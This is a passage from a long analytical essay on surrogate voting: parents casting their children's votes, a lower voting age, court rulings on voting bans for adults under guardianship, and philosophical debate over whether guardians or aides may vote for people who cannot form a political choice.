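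Suppose a government divides a budget between schools and a service that benefits everyone, such as street cleaning. In this invented example, parents want 60 percent to go to schools and other adults want 30 percent. In a simple version of the model, where both groups are equally willing to switch parties, each party does best by offering the average of the two figures, weighted by each group's votes. American parents who live with their children are about a quarter of adult citizens, so schools would get about 37 percent. If these parents also cast their children's votes, they would have 42 percent of all votes, and schools would get about 43 percent.

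Rizzolli and colleagues also let people in their model choose how many children to have, and they treat education as an investment that benefits society over time. They conclude that Demeny voting raises both the birth rate and spending on education. Under some conditions, it also makes people without children better off in the long run, presumably because they share in the benefits of that education.

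In the invented example, schools gain only because parents want more spent on them than other adults do. If the two groups wanted the same spending, moving votes between them would change nothing. Kleinfeld and Sachs say that parents have good reason to support schools and parental leave. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on how parents lean, and some of it does not fit that view. Wolf and colleagues analysed interviews in which parents focused more on the short term than childless people did. Stephanopoulos suggests that people busy with nappies and bills may have little attention left for the distant future.

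Kleinfeld and Sachs opened their original article with school closures during the pandemic, which they treated as a decision that went against families because children could not vote. Fishkin replies that the conflict was mostly among parents. White parents tended to want schools to reopen quickly, while Black and Hispanic parents tended to want teaching to stay remote. He cites a national survey that found "virtually no difference" between the views of parents and non-parents. If that is right, doubling every parent's vote would have barely changed the outcome.

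### Does anyone own a vote for private interests?

Fishkin thinks that even a parent who voted faithfully for a child's interests would be misusing the vote. An election, unlike a decision about a child's surgery, determines how a whole community will govern itself, and each citizen has a duty to vote for what they think is best for everyone, including other people's children. On this view, nobody has a vote to protect private interests, so a parent can't cast one for a child. Knowing one child well gives the parent no special authority over how to divide resources among all children. Fishkin also asks why a single parent of five should have three times the say of a married parent of two.

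Fishkin supports this view with a familiar puzzle. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a person who cared only about his own interests wouldn't bother to vote. Yet millions of people do, many of them out of a sense of duty or loyalty to a movement. These motives explain turnout better than they explain which candidate people choose, since someone can vote out of duty and still pick the candidate who will cut his taxes. But Fishkin also cites a 1980 study by David Sears and colleagues, which found that voters' ideas about the common good shaped their choices more than their personal interests did.

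Kleinfeld and Sachs see no need to choose between the two accounts. They argue that people vote for what they think is just, but that their circumstances bias their sense of justice, and giving everyone a vote helps correct this bias. Fishkin agrees that women and Black Americans needed votes of their own, which makes it hard for him to say that children can rely on the goodwill of strangers. He answers that equal citizenship entitles all non-voters to the same kind of representation, through the community as a whole. This protects a child's equal standing more clearly than it protects practical interests such as her schooling.

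Kleinfeld and Sachs's argument is harder to make when an election is about moral questions. A six-year-old has no view about a foreign war. If his mother votes against it for herself and again for him, Fishkin would say that she has just had two votes. Kleinfeld and Sachs say this may be the hardest question they face. They answer that people have moral as well as material interests, such as growing up in a decent society, and that part of a parent's role is to decide what those interests are. The law already gives parents this role when it lets a mother sue a school district for racial discrimination in her son's name, even if he is embarrassed and wants the case to go away. The child could not decide this himself, because the question is what sort of person he should become.

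This is a serious answer, and it explains how a mother could cast two identical ballots in good faith, but it also makes capture nearly impossible to detect. The mother who wanted the tax cut would betray her son if she used his ballot for it, because she believes the school would be better for him. A mother who had never asked herself which was better for her son could cast the same two ballots and say, truthfully enough, that low taxes are part of the world she wants for him. The argument is also weaker when the vote concerns a war rather than a school. A child has a distinctive stake in the school, but he shares his interest in living in a just country with everyone, so his mother's second vote mainly gives extra weight to her opinion of what justice requires.

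### Letting older children vote for themselves

Some children do have views about wars. Fishkin imagines a high-school student who campaigns for a cause and wins over people in her community but not her parents, who then cast her vote against it. He calls this "democratic ventriloquism". At present she can't vote, but nobody votes in her name either. Fishkin would lower the voting age to 14 so that she could vote herself.

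The evidence that 16-year-olds are competent to vote is better than the evidence for 14-year-olds. Austria has let 16-year-olds vote at every level of government since 2007, and researchers there found no consistent difference in quality between their choices and those of slightly older first-time voters. Fishkin cites two more studies in which 16-year-olds resembled young adults in political knowledge and similar respects, and one of them found the same for 14-year-olds. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that voting requires experience of how a society works, which even teenagers who do well on a civics test have not had time to gain. They also like having 18 as a clear age at which Americans take on most adult rights and duties, and they worry that campaigns would aim targeted advertising and paid influencers at 13- and 14-year-olds.

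The worry about campaigns is reasonable, but the argument from experience is open to a general objection. Weinstock (2021) argues in *What's So Funny About Voting Rights for Children?* that a reason for excluding children should not also apply to many adults. He adds that children's present abilities are a poor guide to what they could do, because those abilities depend partly on how a society prepares them. Kleinfeld and Sachs admit that many adults lack the insight they have in mind, and say that wrongly excluding competent adults would be the greater danger. That explains why the law shouldn't test adults, but not why a 16-year-old who votes as well as a 19-year-old should wait.

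A lower voting age would still leave out most children. The United States has about four million children of each age, so a voting age of 14 would give the vote to about 16 million people and exclude about 56 million. Even a voting age of six, which the political philosopher David Runciman has suggested, would exclude about 24 million. Kleinfeld and Sachs doubt that teenagers would use their votes to help infants, with whom they have little in common. Neither side offers data on this.

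Parents' extra votes are compatible with a lower voting age. Fishkin urges Kleinfeld and Sachs to add a lower voting age to their plan, and they say they could imagine accepting one as part of a compromise. Parents would then vote only for younger children, few of whom have political wishes, so they would rarely override what a child wants. But a mother voting for a six-year-old would still be deciding for herself what his interests are.

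Lowering the voting age does not help adults who have lost the vote because of mental incapacity. Kleinfeld and Sachs would have guardians vote for them, by the same reasoning they apply to parents. Several courts have had to decide whether a state may take the vote away from such adults at all.

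## How have courts treated voting bans on people under guardianship?

When a citizen is placed under guardianship, the law can end her right to vote automatically, end it only if a court separately finds that she is unable to vote, or leave it alone. In the family of four, under an automatic ban, the judge who puts the mother in charge of her 25-year-old daughter's money and medical care also takes away the daughter's vote, perhaps without anyone in the courtroom mentioning elections.

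### Which rule applies where

Each U.S. state sets its own rule on voting by people under guardianship. *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, lists nine states with an automatic ban and nine with no restriction. Most other states and Washington, D.C., remove the right to vote only after a court finds that the person lacks the capacity to vote. The list predates November 2026, when Virginia voted to replace its automatic ban.

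| Rule | American states | Some other democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ban | Arizona, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah, West Virginia, and Virginia until its amendment takes effect | Bulgaria, Poland |
| Ban after an individual finding | Most others, including California and Maryland | Hungary |
| No ban | Colorado, Illinois, Indiana, Kansas, Michigan, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Vermont | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |

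Other counts differ because the first two categories are hard to separate. The National Disability Rights Network (2023), in *Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship*, found blanket bans in at least 12 states, but it included bans based on local policy or practice. Mother Jones (2024) counted only seven, because it put Arizona in a separate group of states where people under guardianship lose the vote by default but can ask a judge to restore it. Nobody knows how many people the bans affect. The usual estimate is that 1.3 million American adults had guardians or conservators in 2018, but it relies on patchy state data, and no federal agency records how many of them lost the vote.

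Several other democracies have dropped their bans. In March 2019 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, counted 16 member states whose rules kept a total of about 800,000 disabled people from voting. France and Germany abolished their restrictions that year. Japan had done so in 2013, after a Tokyo court ruled for a woman with Down's syndrome who had lost her vote when her father became her guardian.

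### American courts and the automatic ban

Maine's constitution barred people "under guardianship for reasons of mental illness" from voting. Three women challenged the ban just before the 2000 presidential election, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in *Doe v. Rowe* (Singal, 2001).

During the case, the state argued that a probate court, the kind that appoints guardians, could exempt someone from the ban by expressly letting them keep the vote. Two of the three women applied for this exemption. Jane Doe, who was 33 and had bipolar disorder, asked the judge in her county and got her vote back four days before the election. Jill Doe, who was 75 and also had bipolar disorder, asked the judge in her own county, who refused the same day because he thought the constitution forbade it. Her psychiatrist believed that she could not make responsible decisions about her treatment but was fully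 able to vote based on her own strong opinions. The third woman, June Doe, was in hospital and could not apply in time. She had earned a high-school diploma while under guardianship, and when a psychiatrist went through a ballot with her, she said she would rather not vote on questions she knew nothing about.

Singal found that Maine had denied the women due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a state takes away a basic liberty. He weighed the women's interest in voting, the risk of a mistake and the burden that better procedures would place on the state. Nobody had warned the women that they could lose the right to vote under guardianship, so they had no real chance to argue about it, and a warning would have placed very little burden on the state. Two of them had gone on voting for a time, unaware of the ban.

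He also found that the ban violated equal protection. Because voting is a fundamental right, the state had to show that the ban was closely tailored to a compelling interest. Both sides accepted that Maine had a compelling interest in ensuring that voters understand "the nature and effect" of voting and can make their own choice. But the ban excluded Jill and June Doe, whose doctors said they could do both. For twenty years, officials had let people under guardianship for dementia or intellectual disability vote, whether or not they understood the election. The state offered to reinterpret the ban so that it covered every kind of mental incapacity and applied only after a judge had examined the person's ability to vote. Singal thought the proposed hearing would be fair enough, but that only Maine's legislature or voters could introduce it.

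The ruling is a strong argument against using guardianship as a substitute for evidence about a person's capacity to vote. It is much weaker authority on whether a state may test a voter's understanding, because both sides assumed that it may. In 2023, Maine's voters rejected a proposal to remove the unenforceable ban from the state constitution, with 53.4 percent voting no.

Missouri's constitution bars anyone who has a guardian "by reason of mental incapacity" from voting, and the ban has survived a challenge in a federal appeals court. The challengers were an advocacy group, Missouri Protection and Advocacy Services, and Bob Scaletty, who had paranoid schizophrenia and a full guardian. Election officials in Kansas City turned Scaletty away in 2004, even though the court order appointing his guardian expressly preserved his right to vote.

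Scaletty's order helped defeat the case. In *Missouri Protection and Advocacy Services, Inc. v. Carnahan*, Chief Judge Loken (2007) reasoned that Missouri did not have an automatic ban, because a probate court could let Scaletty keep his vote. He agreed that an automatic ban would fail if challenged by, for example, someone who had a guardian only because of a physical disability. The advocacy group also argued that some people who had lost the vote were able to use it, but the group could not press this remaining argument because it had no members among them, and the court wanted to hear from an actual person with an actual incapacity. Scaletty's own claim failed because the officials had only made a mistake, which they corrected, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Prye v. Blunt*, the same lawsuit under an earlier name.

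In 2009 a Missouri state court contradicted Loken's description of Missouri law. It refused to restore the vote to a man under guardianship because it read the ban as leaving judges no discretion. The National Disability Rights Network therefore calls Loken's conclusion an error. Courts split in a similar way over Minnesota's constitution in 2012. A federal court read it as allowing individual decisions, while a state judge read the same words as an outright ban and struck the ban down.

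Even if Loken was right about the judges' powers, a person with a full guardian in Missouri loses the vote unless the order says otherwise, so keeping it depends on somebody thinking to ask. To appoint a guardian, a Missouri court must find that someone cannot take in information or communicate decisions well enough to secure food, shelter, safety and other basic care. Loken also thought that this finding was itself a sign that the person could not vote. Jill Doe's case suggests that it is a poor guide, because a person can be unable to manage her illness and still know whom she wants as president.

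Legislatures have done little to settle the matter. State lawmakers introduced 51 bills on voting and guardianship between 2023 and 2025, but none of the 15 that would have expanded voting rights passed. In 2024 the US Justice Department advised that the Americans with Disabilities Act bars states from disqualifying voters merely because they have guardians, but someone still has to sue a state that does so.

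Virginia is the main exception. Under its old constitution, anyone a court found incapacitated in any way lost the vote. The new text, quoted in the Virginia Department of Elections' *Proposed Constitutional Amendment, Question 3*, takes the vote only from people whom a court has found "to lack the capacity to understand the act of voting". Under that wording, people already under guardianship should regain the vote unless a court has made that specific finding about them. This could matter a great deal, because 96 percent of the guardianships granted in Virginia between 2015 and 2021 were full ones, and only ten people had their rights restored in those years.

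Mother Jones reported in *A 124-year-old voting ban designed to silence Black Virginians is finally gone* (2026) that the amendment passed by more than ten points. The result is weak evidence of what Virginians think of guardianship, because the same ballot question restored the vote to people leaving prison, and most of the public argument was about them. Maine's voters rejected a ballot question that dealt only with guardianship.

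### Europe's courts and the United Nations

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on an automatic ban in *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010). A Hungarian court had placed Kiss, who had manic depression, under partial guardianship in 2005 because he sometimes wasted money and was occasionally aggressive, though he looked after himself adequately. The next year he found he was not on the electoral register. Hungary's constitution barred everyone under partial or full guardianship from voting, about 0.75 percent of adults.

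The Court accepted Hungary's aim of reserving the vote for people who can weigh the consequences of their decisions, but no judge had considered whether Kiss could do this. The Court held that a state needs very weighty reasons to restrict the rights of people with mental disabilities, because they have suffered so much prejudice. It also held that a state may not treat them all alike merely because they have guardians.

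Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against its country's ban on different grounds in January 2019. The electoral law excluded more than 80,000 people who had a court-appointed custodian for all their affairs, as well as people held in psychiatric hospitals after offences for which they were not criminally responsible. But German courts appoint a custodian only when other arrangements are not enough. A woman with severe dementia who had signed a power of attorney while she was well would need no custodian and could vote, while a woman with equally severe dementia who had not signed one would get a custodian and lose her vote. The court ruled that a distinction based on such chance circumstances was unequal and discriminated against disabled people. Like the judges in Strasbourg, it said that a legislature could in principle exclude people who are unable to take part in political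 communication. The Bundestag dropped the exclusion that year without replacing it.

Two 2021 decisions show that the European Court may accept a voting ban when someone has examined the individual case. In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark*, two men could not vote in the 2015 parliamentary election because Danish courts had removed their legal capacity. The Court found no violation. Danish judges removed legal capacity only after examining each person's circumstances, and the ban affected about 0.046 percent of adults, a far smaller share than in Hungary. Parliament had also been narrowing the ban, first by letting people in the men's position vote in local and European elections and later by letting judges remove only part of a person's legal capacity. But the Danish judges had examined whether the men could manage their own affairs, without separately asking whether they could vote. Denmark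 thus treated an inability to manage one's affairs as an inability to vote, an inference the Maine judge had refused to draw.

*Caamaño Valle v. Spain* began with a mother in much the same position as the one in the family of four. As her daughter approached 18, she asked a Spanish court to place her daughter under guardianship but let her keep the vote. The judge examined the daughter, concluded that she was very easily influenced and did not understand the consequences of voting, and took the vote away. Spain abolished such bans in 2018, restoring the vote to about 100,000 people. The European Court still ruled, by six votes to one, that the original decision had been lawful, because the judge had genuinely examined the daughter's abilities.

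The United Nations committee that monitors the 2006 disability convention had already rejected this approach. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), it considered complaints from six Hungarians with intellectual disabilities who had been barred from voting in the 2010 elections under the same rule as Kiss. By then Hungary had changed its constitution so that a judge would decide each case separately, which it saw as the proper response to the *Kiss* judgment. The committee found that the new rule also violated the convention. The convention's article on political participation contains no exception for people who fail an assessment, and the committee considered it discriminatory to assess only disabled people, however carefully a judge does it. It told Hungary to help people vote rather than assess their ability to do so.

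The two bodies interpret different treaties, which explains part of the disagreement. The European Convention requires elections that express the opinion of the people and leaves governments some room to decide who votes. The European Court also noted that European countries still disagree about these bans, and it did not consider itself bound to interpret its convention the way the UN committee interprets the newer treaty. The court's judgments bind the states concerned, while the committee's findings have mainly moral and political weight.

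The European Court and the committee also disagree about what an election needs. In the court's view, a voter who cannot weigh the consequences of a choice may cast a vote that doesn't express an opinion. The committee does not think this danger, if it is one, justifies singling out disabled people. Its position is most convincing in a case like the Spanish one, because plenty of voters without a diagnosis are easily led and have only a vague idea of what their vote will do. It is harder to see how a woman who cannot indicate a preference at all benefits from the right to vote. But the argument for excluding her is no stronger, since she will not cast a ballot unless somebody else decides how to mark it.

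### What a test of capacity asks

If judges may assess voters individually, they need to know what to ask, and William Pughsley's case shows how easily a hearing can turn to the wrong questions. Pughsley, a Maryland man with an intellectual disability, lives in a group home, and his parents are his guardians. In 2023, when he was 36, the family asked a court to let him vote with his parents' help. He testified that he wanted to vote, that it was important to him and that he talked about it at home. Asked to name a Republican who might run for president, he said Biden. He then named Kamala Harris as a Democrat and Barack Obama as his favourite president, and he knew that the president lives in the White House. When the judge asked why voting was important to him, he did not answer.

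The trial judge told Pughsley's parents that they could not help him, then refused the request because he had not shown "some base level of understanding of the political process". Maryland's statute does not require such understanding. A person with a guardian loses the vote only if clear and convincing evidence shows that he cannot, even with help, communicate that he wants to vote. In June 2025 the state's appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Beachley, *In the Matter of William Pughsley*, held that the trial judge had added a test and should have let the parents help their son understand and answer the questions. The appeals court cancelled the refusal and sent the case back for a new decision.

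Pughsley's hearing mixed three kinds of test. A question about who is running measures political knowledge, while other tests measure whether someone understands what an election is. In 2005 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and two colleagues turned the standard from the Maine case into a short interview about an imaginary election for governor between two candidates. The interviewer asks what people will do on election day to pick the governor and how the winner will be decided, then describes the candidates and asks the person to choose one. Someone who has never heard of Biden could do well on it. Virginia's new rule refers to "the act of voting", which seems to call for questions like these.

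Under the third test, which Maryland and California use, a person only has to be able to communicate a wish to vote. Before 2016, a Californian with a guardian (the state calls them conservators) could lose the right to vote for being unable to complete the registration form. Now a court can take that right away only if it finds that she cannot express a desire to vote even with help. The American Bar Association recommended a test of this kind in 2007, and by 2023 six states had passed similar laws. Some of these laws require a "specific" desire to vote. The National Disability Rights Network would leave out the word "specific" because a strict judge could use it to bring back the longer examination.

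The main objection to the first two tests is that no one else has to take them. The lawyer for Pughsley's parents told the court that many members of the public couldn't name the vice president, and that nobody questions their right to vote. The National Disability Rights Network compares capacity tests to the literacy tests that southern states once used to keep Black citizens from voting. The federal Voting Rights Act supports this comparison, but it may not be enough to prohibit capacity tests. The Act severely restricts literacy tests, which it defines to include tests of whether a person can "understand or interpret any matter", and it forbids officials to apply different standards to different voters in the same area. However, another federal law allows states to remove voters for "mental incapacity", courts have disagreed about whether the ban on unequal standards extends beyond race,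 and no court had ruled on the argument in a disability case when the Network wrote.

A state could answer that a guardianship gives it a reason to test someone, which it doesn't have for other voters. This is a fair reply to the complaint that only some people are tested, but it doesn't justify holding them to a higher standard. If other voters can be wrong about such facts and still vote, Pughsley's mistake about Biden's party shouldn't count against him.

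Supporters of California's test argue that the way to find out whether someone can vote is to let her try. A director at the American Bar Association compared it to letting someone get on a bicycle to see whether she can ride. A person who can't make a choice won't manage to complete a ballot, even with help. This works well as long as the helper doesn't make the choice for the voter. The judge in Pughsley's case worried that if she granted the request, his parents might have "just imputed their decision for his decision". She was wrong about the law, and she had stopped the parents from showing how they would assist him, but her concern was reasonable because a completed ballot doesn't show who made the choice.

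Maryland tries to deal with this by regulating the helper instead of examining the voter. Under its 2022 law on supported decision-making, a supporter must follow the adult's wishes even if they seem unreasonable to him, and may not pressure her or decide for her. When the adult has a guardian, a court must approve any agreement that affects the guardian's authority, and the agreement must include a plan for handling conflicts of interest. The Pughsleys had not given the court a written agreement, so the judge had to guess what kind of help they had in mind.

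### Who gets the ballot when a ban falls

None of these courts gave a vote to a guardian. In Maine, the three women sued through their guardian, the state's own Department of Human Services, but the department asked that they be allowed to vote and did not ask to vote in their place. Pughsley's parents likewise asked to support him. The mother in the Spanish case wanted her daughter to have the vote. Striking down a ban restores the right to the person who lost it, so the judges didn't need to consider what happens if that person can't use it.

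In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets other people make many decisions for an adult who can't make them herself, including where she lives and what medical treatment she receives. But under section 29, nothing in the Act permits anyone to decide for her how to vote in an election for public office or a referendum. In 2006, Parliament abolished the common-law rule that a person's mental state could make her legally incapable of voting. So if the daughter in the family of four lived in England, she would have the right to vote whatever her abilities, and her mother could not exercise it for her. The daughter could have help casting her vote if she were able to form a choice, but otherwise it would go unused.

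France reached a similar position in 2019, when adults under guardianship regained the vote. By law, they exercise this right personally, and their guardian cannot represent them.

In both countries, the objection to a ban is that it tells a citizen she may not vote. Lifting the ban removes that insult even if she never casts a ballot, and neither country treats the unused vote as a wrong to be remedied. Kleinfeld and Sachs think that a vote also protects a person's interests, so they see an unused ballot as a continuing loss and would have the guardian cast it. The courts' reasoning does not rule this out, since all of the cases were about taking votes away, but it gives the proposal little support. The judges who struck down bans did so mostly because a particular person might be able to choose for herself, and that reason does not apply when she cannot.

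## May a guardian vote for someone who cannot form a political choice?

Martha Nussbaum would let a guardian vote on such a person's behalf. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), she argues that people with cognitive disabilities are equal citizens and that the law must give them political rights on equal terms. She includes people who will never have an opinion about an election.

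### Nussbaum's argument

Khorasanee and Carter describe three levels of impairment in Nussbaum's account. Some people could vote today if officials removed obstacles such as stigma. Others already have settled views and need only a translator. People at the most severe level cannot form a coherent political view, or cannot communicate one to anybody. Suppose the daughter in the family of four is at this level. She enjoys music and is calmer with some people than with others, but nobody has found a way to ask her about a candidate.

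Nussbaum's argument that her mother should vote for her runs roughly as follows:

1. The daughter is the equal of every other citizen, however severe her impairment.
2. Treating citizens as equals requires giving each of them the same political rights, including the vote, so that everyone's interests count.
3. The daughter cannot use a vote herself.
4. The law already lets guardians act for people like her over property and contracts.
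5. The law should therefore let her guardian vote on her behalf and in her interests.

Nussbaum argues, in a passage that Kleinfeld and Sachs quote, that a mother who thinks of her daughter when she votes "still has but a single vote, hers", although two people have interests at stake. She also rejects incompetence as a reason to deny the daughter a vote, because any such reason would also exclude docile people and people who vote knowing nothing about the candidates.

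The argument requires the guardian's vote both to protect the daughter's interests and to show that she is an equal citizen. A vote could protect her interests without showing her equality, and most of Nussbaum's critics think a guardian's vote could do no more than that.

### Whose vote would it be?

In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan consider people with what they call radical cognitive limitations, who lack self-consciousness and cannot reason about what to do. They deny that a surrogate can secure political rights for this group, though they accept that helpers can do so for most people with milder impairments.

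Wasserman and McMahan first ask why Nussbaum would not extend surrogate voting to animals. Wolves also have interests, and would benefit if someone voted on their behalf against politicians who favor shooting them from helicopters. Nussbaum would presumably answer that wolves lack human dignity, but Wasserman and McMahan think this phrase is only a placeholder for an argument until someone explains what dignity is and why it matters. A twelve-year-old boy has human dignity and understands far more about politics than the daughter does, yet no country gives him a surrogate to vote for him, and few people think this insults his dignity.

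If the boy doesn't need a surrogate because his parents already vote with him in mind, then the daughter doesn't need one either while her parents are alive. The fact that he will vote when he is older is not a reason to deny him a surrogate now, since nobody would tell a 30-year-old that she can wait until she is 50 to vote. Wasserman and McMahan conclude that a person can have full moral status without a right to vote.

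This argument works only against someone who accepts that children have no votes. Kleinfeld and Sachs do not accept that, and would give both the boy and the daughter surrogates. Nussbaum's point about the single vote also answers the suggestion that parents are already sufficient surrogates. The case of the wolves is harder to answer, because a defender of guardians' votes has to explain why only citizens' interests count in elections.

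The other objection would apply even if every child had a surrogate. Wasserman and McMahan argue that voting means making a decision based on a judgment. The mother can make a decision that is good for her daughter, but the daughter neither guides nor endorses it, so it remains the mother's. They compare this to moving someone's arm in a way she enjoys, which differs from helping her move it.

Wasserman and McMahan find the problem even plainer in Nussbaum's proposal for juries. Jurors must set their personal interests aside, and Nussbaum accepts that a guardian on a jury would use her own judgment and that there would be no point in bringing the disabled person into the jury room. She cares that the person's name is in the pool, with an equal chance to serve. They reply that the court would be as likely to summon this person as anyone else, but that the person would have no chance of serving.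 They also imagine a guardian who is summoned twice, once for herself and once for her ward, and votes to acquit in one role and to convict in the other.

An ordinary voter is free to back a charming candidate who will harm her. A guardian may not use her ward's vote this way, because her duty is to protect the ward's interests. The guardian therefore has a narrower power than other voters. This is also the answer to Nussbaum's comparison with ignorant voters, who still make their own choices, even if they choose badly.

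I think that is the right answer to the claim that the mother's vote would express her daughter's equality as a voter. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about interests, since Wasserman and McMahan allow that a surrogate might represent those adequately. They contrast Nussbaum with Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who would also have trustees represent citizens who can't assess their own interests. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this an exclusion from the right to vote, and they accept that it carries some stigma because they think the protection is worth it. Their version of the proposal is more candid, but it gives up what Nussbaum cares about most.

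The objection is also weaker for someone who used to have political views. If a woman with advanced dementia once told her family what she valued, a surrogate who follows her statements is arguably carrying out her will. But a person's statements can conflict. In a case from University of Miami teaching material, a guardian must decide what to do for a man who always voted for Democrats but now, with limited capacity, says he wants a Republican. Still, unlike the daughter, he has expressed preferences that a helper can work with.

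### Building a choice with an aide

Khorasanee and Carter object to Nussbaum's guardian for a different reason. They compare her to an enlightened monarch, who may weigh every subject's interests equally and still leave them all without power. They prefer a supported vote, in which an aide helps the person form her own choice, and they describe three ways the aide could do this.

An aide who acts as an expert knows more about politics than the voter, as a lawyer knows more about law than a client, so he selects what matters and explains it in terms she can follow. This suits a person with a severe impairment who has some strong likes but cannot arrange them into a view about an election. A Socratic aide asks questions without adding information. This helps a person whose preferences are fairly coherent but who struggles to weigh them against each other, which Khorasanee and Carter think can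 happen with Down's syndrome or ADHD. A deliberative aide offers facts and arguments and listens to the replies, but must not try to win the argument. If someone with Alzheimer's disease has clear values but forgets who the candidates are, this aide can keep reminding her and see how she responds.

All three methods require some distance between the aide and the voter. A carer's job includes overruling bad decisions, such as walking into traffic or drinking something poisonous, but the aide has to help with a decision even if he thinks it is bad for the voter or finds it repugnant. Khorasanee and Carter point out that doctors avoid treating their friends because affection can distort their judgment, and that patients may hide embarrassing facts from a doctor they know socially. A disabled woman has even more reason to be careful about disagreeing with the person who looks after her every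 day.

The most demanding safeguard Khorasanee and Carter suggest is to use several aides. After a briefing from the voter's family and carers, each aide would work with her privately, and then the aides would vote among themselves on which candidate she would want. This is intended to protect against mistakes and fraud, but it would also help show whether the choice was hers. If four aides working separately chose four different candidates, the choices probably came from the aides. Agreement would be more encouraging, although aides with the same training might all make the same assumptions.

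A sceptic may say that an aide, unlike a notebook or a walking stick, has opinions of his own. Khorasanee and Carter reply that a chief executive also relies on researchers to do part of her thinking, and that an aide can at least aim to be this kind of tool. But the executive can ask the researchers to explain themselves, and can sack them. The comparison works for a voter who can reject an aide's suggestion, but it weakens as she becomes less able to. Khorasanee and Carter say that the more severe the impairment, the more the aide will have to interpret instead of advise. For example, an aide who knows only that a woman loves music must decide whether she would want a bigger arts budget, and how much she would give up for it.

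Khorasanee and Carter therefore disagree with Wasserman and McMahan less than it first appears. Khorasanee and Carter are mainly concerned with people who respond to prompts, while Wasserman and McMahan are concerned with people who could not evaluate an aide's suggestion. Khorasanee and Carter doubt that there are many such people, but they have no method for them.

### A voter who has never told anyone what she thinks

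In *Competence and Equality*, the philosopher Attila Mráz (2016) describes an imaginary 37-year-old man, Chris, who has a severe mental disability. Chris enjoys sunsets, likes some politicians on television and dislikes others, and wishes his parents could work less. His parents tell him that one candidate is promising roughly that. With a little help, Chris could probably choose.

In later work, he turned to adults who cannot communicate a political judgment and never could. Such a person may have no political judgment, or she may express one in a way that nobody understands. He thinks the law should presume that every adult can make political judgments, whether or not a particular person can. It is then hard to say what a supporter should do when she has tried hard and still has no idea what the person's judgment is.

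The UN disability committee says the supporter should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences. One objection is that this treats preferences and judgments as the same thing, although we learn about them in different ways. A carer can discover preferences by watching. Over the years, she may notice that a woman likes being outdoors and prefers soft-spoken officials to loud ones. A judgment is a decision about which preferences to act on. The same woman might love parks and still vote to fund a community centre because it helps people who are worse off than she is. Nobody could work that out from seeing her smile in the park. If she can't tell us, we have only her preferences to go on, and any vote that a carer bases on them rests on the carer's judgment.

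He then asks whether respect for the voter could justify such a vote, and considers three accounts of respect.

*Respect as opacity.* On the first account, from the philosopher Ian Carter, respecting people means not looking inside them to assess their abilities or motives. If we presume that the daughter has political judgments, then voting on the basis of her preferences treats her as though we could read her decision off her behaviour. So her mother should leave the vote unused. The same rule would be cruel in a hospital, where a patient might die because nobody consented to her treatment. But one unused vote does the daughter no comparable harm, so nothing outweighs the disrespect of voting for her.

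That comparison is fair for a single vote, but Nussbaum, like Kleinfeld and Sachs, is defending a rule that would apply to everyone in the daughter's position. Politicians might notice a group of new votes even if no single one mattered. The group is small, though. If all of the estimated 1.3 million American adults with guardians had surrogates, the surrogates would add only about half a percent to the number of potential votes, and many of those adults could vote for themselves.

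He does not accept opacity as a guide to politics. It suits people who want others to stay out of their private affairs, but it implies that they are isolated from each other, and citizens who share a government depend on each other in many ways.

*Respect as equal status.* On the second account, the right to vote matters because it publicly marks a person as an equal. This explains why a ban insults even someone who would never use her vote, but not why anyone should cast one for her. He thinks supporters of this account can say more than they usually do. If some citizens never take part in ruling while others rule them, power is unequal, even when the laws happen to suit them. This is worse when those who never take part all belong to a historically oppressed group. But a surrogate vote doesn't fix the inequality, because the mother would gain power and the daughter would still have none.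 Equal status therefore explains why it is regrettable that the daughter never votes, but it doesn't justify her mother voting for her.

*Respect as political care.* The third account draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on each other. On this account, citizens owe one another care, and some of it has to be political because a person's welfare depends on public services and laws. A good carer helps a person carry out their own decisions where possible, and otherwise can act on what she knows the person likes and needs. She doesn't have to claim that the resulting vote is the person's own decision, so the distinction between judgments and preferences no longer rules it out.

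Only this account permits a surrogate vote, and only where the law already allows one. It doesn't oblige a carer to cast one. The mother could instead use her own vote with her daughter in mind, or join a campaign for better disability services. Mráz also leaves aside reasons unrelated to respect for the voter, such as the integrity of elections. He gave one such reason in his thesis, where he argued that political equality gives us some reason to exclude votes that merely carry someone else's electoral will. A surrogate vote for the daughter fits that description very well, so it might not be permissible once we weigh all the reasons.

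### When claiming to support someone is disrespectful

The UN committee's approach assumes that interpreting a person's will is always more respectful than deciding for her. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, argues that it can be less respectful. She writes about decisions in general, and most of her cases are medical.

She first distinguishes support from surrogacy, using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Groll. A surgeon asks two men whether they want a feeding tube, and both refuse. Bob is able to make medical decisions, so his refusal settles the matter. Carl is not, so the surgeon considers his health and how much a forced operation would distress him, and decides not to operate. Both men get what they asked for, but only Bob made the decision. By this test, a mother is still a surrogate if she votes for the party her daughter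 seems to like because she thinks it would be good for her daughter to get her way.

Barclay also describes Steve, a blind man with a profound intellectual disability whose one great pleasure is eating. He is losing the ability to swallow and keeps choking, and his doctor wants to feed him through a tube. Nobody knows whether Steve would give up eating to stay alive. His love of eating doesn't settle it, because many people who love food would accept the tube. A supporter who announced that Steve had decided to refuse it would be making this up, and treating his mind as something she can enter and operate. Barclay compares her to a man who tells everybody what his wife thinks. Barclay finds it more respectful for a surrogate to admit that she doesn't know what Steve wants and is therefore choosing what seems best for him.

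Her main target is Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers's theory that a trustee can serve as a mental prosthesis, doing some or all of a person's reasoning for her. Khorasanee and Carter borrow from this theory. McCarthy and Howard also criticise it in *Supported Decision-Making*, arguing that support in medical decisions is better understood as collaboration. Khorasanee and Carter want something similar from their aides, so the criticism mainly affects the part of their proposal in which an expert aide has to infer a vote from a few likes and dislikes.

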